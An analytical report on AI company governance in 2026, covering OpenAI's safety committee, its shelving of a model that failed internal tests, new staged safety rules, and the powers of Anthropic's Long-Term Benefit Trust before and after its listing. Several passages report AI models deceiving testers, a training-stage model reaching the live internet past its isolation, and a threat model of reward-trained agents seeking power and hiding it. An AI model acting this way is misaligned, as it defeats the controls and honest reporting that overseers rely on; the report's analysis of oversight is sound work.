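Jain explained the decision, but that does not establish who made it. Under the Framework, the decision would have been up to Altman or his delegate. The public record does not show whether the SAG recommended shelving the model or whether the SSC reviewed it. The shelving cannot have been one of the two delays Kolter described, because he had testified about them four months earlier.

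The SSC may still have had some influence, because managers who expect a veto have a reason to withdraw a model that seems unlikely to pass before the committee blocks it. If this happened at OpenAI, the committee affected the outcome without leaving any record of it. There would also be no record if managers had never thought about the committee.

OpenAI said it would keep GPT-6.1's underlying model and use it for later versions while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Someone had to judge that the new model was safe enough to release, when the company had already missed one release date and its competitors had made progress. The public record does not appear to show who approved GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether the SSC examined it first. That approval would reveal more about the committee than the decision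 to shelve GPT-6.1 does, because a cautious reviewer and a commercial manager would have been more likely to disagree about releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September, eleven days before the second pause began. He wrote in his personal statement that there was a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and said the figures were his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

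Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do all of it, each improvement gives the company more and better automated researchers, which can make further improvements. Progress might speed up so much that superintelligent systems emerge within months. Companies also train their agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust ways of aligning it, people will lose control of it and most people could die.

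He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believed the company could reduce it significantly by slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He said that joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify little of the SSC's work, so it is hard to judge by that standard.

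Christiano has a vote on the committee but, according to Stokel-Walker, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore hear about commercial plans early without sharing responsibility for the company's results. Kolter, who may attend the same meetings, is in a similar position. If nobody left the committee when Christiano joined, it had five members, and the three besides him and Kolter were also directors of the company.

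*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, notes that Christiano's appointment came only about six weeks before the deadline for adding a director who served only on the Foundation's board. It suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move during the uproar over OpenAI's safety. The timing supports that suspicion, but outside pressure can also produce a good appointment. Christiano had publicly said that OpenAI's present course was too dangerous, so he is unlikely to be an uncritical ally of management.

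His work for the government could also create a conflict of interest. Bloomberg described him in its headline on the appointment as a "US AI adviser". If he kept such a role, he would be advising a government that may regulate OpenAI while owing a duty to OpenAI's Foundation. He might also learn things about competitors' models that he could not properly use on the committee. But experience in government could help him recognise weak testing. In his statement, he did not mention a government post, or say whether he had given one up or would stand aside from some decisions.

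### The new rules of autumn 2026

After the September incident, OpenAI began to set out what it should have to show before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed structured safety documents for every advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. The company called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework.

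OpenAI's safety case for the training behind the September incident had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitoring caught it. Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could see which one had failed. It would have been better still if a reviewer with no stake in the training schedule had challenged that assumption beforehand.

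OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI's safeguards change with the stage of a model's development, as 日本時事新聞 describes. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Advanced training runs have no internet connection. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop the model.

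OpenAI tests a model before staff start using it for their ordinary work, because it will then have access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. These tests check whether the model tends to get around restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models, and publishes the results.

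These rules improve on a procedure that concentrated on releases, since the trouble in July arose before any release. They change less about who makes the decisions. The SAG may check decisions at each stage and the SSC oversees them, but the published description does not require the SSC to approve a model before it moves to the next stage. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, but if staff disagree about disclosing it, the SAG, which management appoints, has the final say. OpenAI has agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor, which might make those decisions easier to check.

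### Pressure from the state and from the business

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The attorney general's office had been investigating the incident since at least early September. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, also demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

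The lawsuit tests state supervision, since the same attorney general negotiated the agreement that protects the SSC's powers. It came four months after the harm, so its main value for oversight may be the evidence it produces. The public knows about the committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's case. If the California case gets far enough to produce documents and testimony, the public could learn when the SSC first heard that agents were misbehaving and how it responded.

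OpenAI was also arguing internally about its commercial direction. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that in August the company's president, Greg Brockman, told Denise Dresser, eight months into her job as chief revenue officer, that her time there was coming to an end. The article links Brockman's push into cybersecurity with a coming confrontation over safety, but Dresser's departure alone doesn't show that anyone overrode a safety objection.

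Cybersecurity is a difficult business for OpenAI because the ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected software is valuable to the people who defend it, but also put Astra over the Critical threshold. OpenAI tries to manage this by offering its strongest cyber abilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted. The more revenue it expects from these customers, the more a strict decision about a cyber model will cost it.

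The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even a reorganisation could matter, because the SAG and the SSC both judge models largely from what such testers tell them. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had its own staff to help the committee check those reports.

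At least one member of the SSC may have financial interests that conflict with its safety role. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Adam D'Angelo, who has served on the committee since its creation, holds shares in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Altman and Brockman also hold shares in Cerebras. Cerebras benefits if OpenAI keeps growing, though a stake in it does not prove bias about any particular model.

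### Cautious managers and an untested veto

One can read the year as evidence that OpenAI's oversight works. The company gave up training time twice, agreed to spend heavily on computing for monitoring, and withdrew a model just before an event where it hoped to impress developers. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence, because the model had failed OpenAI's own tests but had not caused a known public accident. Kolter also said that management had not resisted the committee's earlier requests for delay. In a healthy company, managers would catch most problems themselves, so the SSC would rarely need to use its veto.

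A less favourable reading is that the managers reacted to scandal. They announced the first pause after the July break-in had made headlines, and the second after the controls they had just strengthened failed again. By the time they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, California was investigating the company and another deceptive model could have badly damaged it, so caution may well have been the sensible commercial choice. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra and had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main product.

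Both readings can be true, since managers can care about safety and also fear lawsuits. Customers benefit from a cancelled release whatever the motive. The events of 2026 show that OpenAI's executives will stop valuable work under some conditions. They are much weaker evidence that executives would do the same when no incident is in the news, a competitor is ahead and the company is about to list its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

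The SSC exists for that situation, but no public evidence shows how it would behave. It would be tested if Altman wanted to release a model and the committee objected. This might have happened in the two formal delays, but the lack of resistance suggests that the disagreements were mild or that the delays did little commercial harm. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. The dates and reasons for the two delays would help show whether the committee stopped models that management was ready to sell or agreed with managers who already had doubts.

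## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect members of the company's board, which can halt a release or dismiss the chief executive. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, called it an experiment, and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. By 2026 the Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, although it had been slow to use that right.

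### A share with votes but no money

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, wrote a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into their first investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic and outside lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses in the design. Three of those lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describe the result in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

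The Trust elects directors through its Class T shares, which pay no dividends and would entitle it to nothing if Anthropic went into liquidation. The trustees own no other Anthropic stock, so they have no financial stake in whether a release is profitable or delayed.

However, the trustees must consider profit, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore it on safety questions. The Trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must make sure Anthropic balances all the interests a public benefit corporation has to consider.

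The trust has up to five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive but don't need their consent. Each term lasts one year so that the trustees regularly reconsider one another.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit. On paper, the trustees have a broader right than the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, who is entitled to what the company's directors receive.

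The public has no comparable rights. The Trust is not a charity, so state attorneys general do not supervise it as they do OpenAI's Foundation. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public interest, only Anthropic and its investors would be entitled to sue them.

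If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could ask for the test results and urge the directors to wait. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, apparently without having to give a reason, and the new directors could vote for a delay. This might take weeks, and the model might be on sale by then, so the Trust is better suited to choosing careful directors in advance.

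### From one director to four

Anthropic gave the Trust its power in stages. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors. It would get a second seat in May 2026, or earlier if Anthropic raised $5 billion. It would get a third seat, and with it a majority, in May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion. In that case, the third seat would come eight months after the board determined that the company had reached $6 billion, according to the charter text quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 forum post.

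Anthropic raised the money long before the fixed dates. TIME reported in 2024 that the Trust would get its second seat that July and its third in November, two and a half years early. When Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, the Trust got one of the two new seats. This was the minimum, because the charter requires at least half of any new seats to go to the Trust unless it agrees otherwise.

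The Trust used these rights slowly. Its first election was due in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the result until May 2024. The trustees had picked Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Luke Muehlhauser, another director, stepped down at the same time. The Trust later elected a second director, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trustees also chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to *Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*.

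Sources disagree about the fourth Trust-elected director. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, as a Trust-elected director in April 2026, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, as elected by the holders of common stock. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists them the other way round, but infers Liddell's position by elimination. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it said that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, but not which of them had elected him.

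The answer affects how independent the Trust's majority was. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of the Trust's four directors was a senior manager whom the board was supposed to oversee. If loops is right, the Trust had elected only two of the five directors before Liddell joined. It would then have gained a majority only when Narasimhan joined as the seventh director, although it had been entitled to one since November 2024.

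Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. On either list, the Trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. Anthropic's charter lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So during those months, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, its management could have won most board votes even if all the Trust's directors had opposed it.

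The vacancy gave the chief executive a casting vote that a full board would not have needed. It doesn't prove neglect, since a good candidate may need months to leave another post or sell shares in a competitor, and trustees who expect no dispute may prefer to wait.

### What the charter and the secret agreements allow

Anyone can buy a copy of Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware, but the trust agreement is private. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed in late October 2026, weeks before the listing. Two other private contracts may matter. The charter implies that the Trust is a party to a voting agreement, which, as loops points out, could bind it to elect directors in certain ways. An investors' rights agreement listed decisions for which an ordinary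 board majority might not be enough.

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic added a charter clause that allowed those decisions to require either approval from the director elected by preferred stockholders, who are mainly outside investors, or votes from at least 61 percent of the directors. With three directors out of five (60 percent) or four out of seven (57 percent), the Trust would have needed one more vote.

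Fried and Reiter note that this could in theory have covered every major decision, leaving the Trust's directors able to block proposals but not to pass their own. A safety veto requires only the power to block, so the clause would have limited them less in a dispute over a release that needed the board's approval. It would have mattered more if they had wanted to dismiss the chief executive and the private list included that decision. Anthropic removed the clause from the charter in September 2026, though the investors' director probably kept some powers under the private agreement.

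The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's voting power or of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Fried and Reiter put the notice period at five days. That might be enough time for the trustees to ask their directors to oppose a sale, but it is very little time to find and elect new directors if the current ones support it.

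Bilanz says the Trust can block important company decisions, which would be a stronger power than these notice rights. The charter protects the Trust against changes that would undermine its right to elect directors, but Fried and Reiter found no general veto over mergers or asset sales like the one OpenAI's Foundation has. In most cases, the Trust could block a decision only through the directors it elects.

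Fried and Reiter write that the Trust has no veto over a change to Anthropic's public benefit and need not even be notified of one, but a table in the same paper lists such a veto. The text is probably right, because the charter gives Class T stock votes only on electing directors and on the Trust's own protections. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* lists the articles on Class T stock and on the amendment procedure as specially protected against amendment, but not the article that states the public benefit.

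Anthropic has changed that article before. Willison (2026) compared the versions and found that in 2021 the company promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later changed the wording to "the long term benefit of humanity". The Trust would still have some protection against another change, because a board majority loyal to it could refuse to propose one.

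### How stockholders could override the Trust

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Anthropic reasoned that few people get a new institution right at the first attempt, so there had to be a way to repair it even if the trustees objected. The required majority would rise as the Trust's power and the company's experience with it grew.

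Anthropic did not publish the figures for the vote needed to change the Trust's stock, but its charter sets them in a "Transfer Approval Threshold." Until November 2025, stockholders could meet the threshold with either 75 percent of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own stock, or a majority in each of three groups: the founders' voting common stock, the preferred stock from the first funding round, and the remaining voting preferred stock.

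Both routes then became harder. The threshold for the single vote rose to 85 percent, and the group votes now required 75 percent of the founders' shares, 50 percent of the first-round stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock.

Under the 85 percent rule, anyone who controls slightly more than 15 percent of the votes can protect the Trust. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars, but their shares carried no votes and so could not help reach the 85 percent threshold, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME.

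The founders had much more power to block the change. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven held slightly less than 2 percent of the company in February 2026, or about 13 percent together. If a fifth of Anthropic's equity carried no votes, their shares would have carried about 16 percent of the voting power, just enough to block the 85 percent route. With roughly equal stakes, any two founders could have blocked the other route, because the remaining five would have held only 71 percent of the founders' shares.

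Before the listing, outside investors probably could not have removed the Trust's powers against the founders' wishes. But founders and investors together could have overridden the Trust, and the founders include the executives whom the Trust's directors oversee. The override rule therefore protected the trustees better against impatient investors than against Anthropic's own leaders. The listing changed this balance because it left the founders with 50.1 percent of the general votes, according to Stokel-Walker.

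The charter, at least in its 2024 version, also required the votes of at least 75 percent of the directors to amend the articles on the Trust. On a board of seven that means six votes, so at least three of the Trust's four directors would have had to agree. The trustees could also have replaced a director who seemed likely to vote for the change.

That barrier may not apply if stockholders can change the private trust agreement instead. Morley and colleagues say that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts share the same amendment procedures, which suggests that the thresholds are the same. Their description of the stockholders' override doesn't mention a board vote. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way for other stockholders to overrule the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The public could not read that agreement,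 which contained the most important limit on the trustees.

### The trustees and their experience

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity group Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend. Shah became chair.

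Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 to lead work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees did not replace either of them immediately, and Bahl and Robinson had also left by January 2026. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, had joined, citing his experience at the National Security Council and the State Department. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar then held three of the five places.

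In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a fourth trustee, Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel prize for research on banks and financial crises. The number of trustees fell back to three in August, when Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In October, the trustees added Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026).

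The trustees own no Anthropic stock, but Cuéllar's move showed that they can still go on to work for the company. The published rules include no waiting period for such moves. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing public suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, who served for about seven months. A ban on these moves for a few years would remove the suspicion of influence with few drawbacks.

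Of the eight people who served on the Trust between 2023 and September 2026, only Christiano had made his career in technical AI safety research. Matheny, Fontaine and Cuéllar had relevant experience in security, law or government. The Trust had no AI safety researcher between April 2024 and September 2026. Christiano now votes on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which has power over releases.

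The trustees' main task is to choose directors and judge whether they are doing their job, which does not require testing models themselves. Bernanke knows more than most engineers about how institutions fail under pressure. But some trustee or director has to be able to recognise a weak safety argument, and the directors whom the Trust is known to have elected came from data software, entertainment and medicine. Narasimhan, a physician, probably has the closest experience among them, because he runs a company whose products need safety trials before sale. With no specialists among them, the trustees and these directors depend heavily on Anthropic's own staff to explain the risks. One remedy would be to give the Trust a small staff of its own that Anthropic cannot dismiss.

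Little is known about what the trustees have done beyond electing directors. According to Kahn, they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. They also receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before its release. Their advice may have changed some decisions, but because it is private, outsiders cannot tell whether managers accepted good advice or the trustees never challenged them.

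### Whether the Trust is powerless

The case against the Trust began with the secrecy about stockholders' power to override it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few investors could reach the required majority, they might not have to vote, because the trustees would avoid provoking them for fear of losing their powers. The post also took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the details were embarrassing.

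Anthropic may have had the opposite reason to keep quiet. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. If the Trust was well protected, publishing the details might have alarmed those investors. Anthropic wanted to convince the public that the trustees had real power and investors that they would not use it recklessly, and keeping the agreement private made it easier to reassure both.

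Israel's assurance rested partly on the point that directors elected by the Trust owe stockholders the same duties as the other directors do. Those duties would make it hard for them to destroy the company for the sake of its mission, which OpenAI's old board was willing to consider. But directors of a public benefit corporation have discretion, so they could still delay a model or dismiss a chief executive they had good reason to distrust.

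The charter's figures addressed part of the original criticism. Based on Anthropic's share classes, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable", but still asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. An independent adviser had also said that the stockholders' right to enforce that agreement was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke its rules.

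Fried and Reiter go further and defend the override. They expect investors to use it when trustees or their directors behave unreasonably, and the threat should discourage such behaviour. They argue that if humanity were really in danger, most investors would not want to remove the people trying to prevent the harm, and those who did might fear public anger or government intervention. They concede that the override also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. The headline of Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reflects that concern, though before the listing Wall Street investors would have needed most of the founders to agree to use the override.

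Their defence works best when the danger is obvious. Disputes about releases usually concern uncertain evidence, such as a test result suggesting that a model might help attackers if its safeguards fail. Investors who stand to lose $1 billion from a delay could sincerely believe that the trustees are overreacting, and nobody could prove them wrong before the release. The trustees' main protection in such a case is the requirement for 85 percent of the votes, because a minority that shares their doubts, or merely dislikes a public fight, can block the change.

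Investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that if Anthropic ran short of money, its directors might have to accept a large technology company's terms. Staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Altman. A trustee who wanted to remove Dario Amodei would have to expect a similar response, even if the Trust's legal powers were secure.

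The Trust could elect a majority of the board, and before the listing outside investors alone probably could not take that right away, so "powerless" is too strong. The better criticism is that the trustees made little visible use of the right. They did not announce their first director until May 2024, and in 2026 they left a seat empty for months when filling it would have given their directors a majority. Neither stockholders nor the override explains these delays.

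## Who controls Anthropic since its stock market listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. The founders gained a majority of the votes on most other matters, and together with the employees they can overrule the Trust.

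Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A company can change its first filing before it sells shares to the public, but Anthropic's main voting rules stayed the same in the final prospectus, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes.

### Five classes of shares

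Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Three of them carry only voting rights, and another carries economic rights with almost no voting power.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
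| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

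The general vote covers the matters a company normally puts to its stockholders, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, each existing Class A share carries a smaller part of the vote, but the founders keep their 50.1 percent.

Anthropic's largest partners hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. The shares in the private sale were also all Class N, and went to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. If a partner sells its stock to an unconnected buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but they still share the same 49.9 percent of the vote.

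Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth about $70 billion. The fund can pay for a lot of charitable work, but its shares give it no say over which models Anthropic releases.

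Seven of Anthropic's founders hold the single Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic had long counted among its founders, is not a member. Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

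Unequal voting rights are common in technology companies, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through them. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, which show that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Unlike most founders, Anthropic's have control that does not depend on how many shares they keep. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 percent of Anthropic but still a majority of the general vote.

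### How the votes add up

If the founders nominate three candidates for the board and every other stockholder opposes them, the founders' candidates still win all three seats, because the Class F share alone carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders' Class A shares widen the margin. The trustees choose the other four directors without a stockholder vote. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

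Public investors get a say when no majority of the founders in the LLC supports a position. The founders' Class F votes then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of Class A votes favour a candidate, so do 60 percent of Class F votes. When all seven founders are in the LLC, four can prevent this by voting together.

The Trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors on the board by four to three, so they could delay a model even if Dario Amodei and both of his allies objected. But the founders would need to persuade only one of the four to prevent the delay. They also run the company, so their side would have prepared most of the evidence the directors saw.

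The outside investors lost more board influence in the listing than the trustees did. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, preferred stockholders elected one and the Trust could elect four, according to loops. The preferred stockholders, who were mainly outside investors, had chosen Yasmin Razavi. The founders now decide who fills that seat because they control the general vote.

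Founders and trustees can also block each other on changes to the charter, which generally need approval from both the board and a majority of the voting stock. For example, the Trust's directors could refuse to propose that Anthropic stop being a public benefit corporation, and the founders could refuse to approve it. Public investors would not have enough votes to stop the two groups if they agreed, unless the charter requires a larger majority or a separate vote. Stokel-Walker writes that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

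### The employee vote and the power to overrule the Trust

Zinner notes that one of the trustees' four board seats, held by a "designated" director, requires an additional approval. The board's nominating committee can refer that director's appointment or removal to a vote of employees.

The founders choose three directors and the trustees choose three without needing anyone's agreement, so the designated director may cast the deciding vote when the board is divided. If employees can reject the trustees' candidate for that seat, the trustees have a reason to pick someone the staff already trust. They would also find it harder to remove a designated director the staff liked, even one who had failed to question managers closely.

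Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff had no formal vote, so about 700 of them threatened to leave. Anthropic employees who opposed a Trust decision could help the founders reverse it without threatening to leave.

The need for employees' support limits the founders' power. Anthropic's staff know its models better than any trustee does, and many might side with the Trust if the founders wanted to rush out something dangerous. An employee vote could also settle a dispute with less damage than a mass departure.

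But the employees have their own interests to consider. Their Class E shares have no financial value, but those who also own ordinary stock gain when its price rises. They work for the founders and depend on them for promotion. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had both loyalty and a share sale to consider, and almost all of them sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety, but a vote over a decision to dismiss Dario Amodei would put them under similar pressure.

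The arrangement also addresses an older criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that investors could use the stockholder override, or threaten to use it, against trustees who displeased them.

The override that Mowshowitz describes belongs to the founders and employees, and it appears to have replaced the one that investors shared. If any of the old rule remains and depends on general votes, public investors cannot use it alone, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent of those votes. The listing therefore removed most of the danger that impatient investors would disable the Trust. The trustees now have more reason to worry about the executives their directors oversee.

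The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 required the Trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to convert the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock, according to loops. If the Trust's share ended up with someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would have to follow special provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing.

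### The nominating committee and the safety committee

Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors choose its board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group controls the election of directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee.

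Oddly, the Trust's power now allows the company's president, Daniela Amodei, to help oversee nominations, although Anthropic created the Trust to be independent of its managers. Amodei also chairs the board and belongs to the Founder LLC. The committee she sits on receives advance notice of new trustees and can refer the question of the designated director to the employees. One member may not control a committee, but she can help decide when to use a check on the trustees, whose directors are supposed to oversee her.

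Anthropic could have avoided this by leaving her off the committee, as the ordinary Nasdaq rule would have required. Her advice is useful to the committee because a president knows which skills the board lacks and which candidates would work well with management, but she could give it without a seat.

The board has also set up a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, who had worked at the White House and Microsoft. Neither has a background in AI safety research, so they would need specialist help to challenge a technical report from Anthropic's staff.

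Fried and Reiter say stockholders elected Liddell, while loops believes the Trust elected both men. The committee looks more independent if loops is right. Either way, neither man works at Anthropic.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an explicit right to halt a release. Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's filing shows who has that power at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a decision. The summary of Sharma's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, states that the filing does show who can pause a release.

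The trustees do not control Anthropic. According to Popular AI, the company says in its filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

### Trustees, directors and empty seats

In October 2026 the trustees appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. The other trustees come from global health, foreign policy and central banking, so Stubbs is the one most used to judging technical evidence. He may be better able than his colleagues to see when an experiment fails to support its conclusion, but he does not replace the expertise in AI safety research that the trustees lost when Paul Christiano left in 2024.

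Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters less because the Trust's main task is to choose directors, but the board also lacks safety specialists.

Four of the five trustee seats were filled when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees can renew one another's annual terms by majority vote, without limit. This allows a trustee who performs well to stay for many years, but three trustees who get on well could also keep one another in office, and no outside body votes on renewals.

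A vacancy on the board is more serious than one on the Trust. While Jay Kreps's board seat was empty in 2026, the trustees could not have a majority, and the charter then in force let Dario Amodei break ties. The founders do not face this risk, because they control the vote and can always fill their own three seats.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in the LLC has stayed below three for 90 days. At least five of the seven must therefore leave before the founders lose their special vote. Until then, those who stay cast the whole 50.1 percent. If only three remained, two of them, possibly the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, would form a majority and could control the general vote of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

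After the share disappears, ordinary Class A stockholders will decide the general vote. To slow any change of control, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. KSL compares this to the US Senate. It notes that companies once used such boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies now elect every director annually.

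An investor who wanted to replace all the directors elected by stockholders would probably need several elections, and the Trust would still have its four directors. The founders' departure would also remove one of the two groups that together can now overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the founders leave. Because the Trust's share does not expire, the trustees may have the most power after everyone who designed the Trust has left Anthropic.

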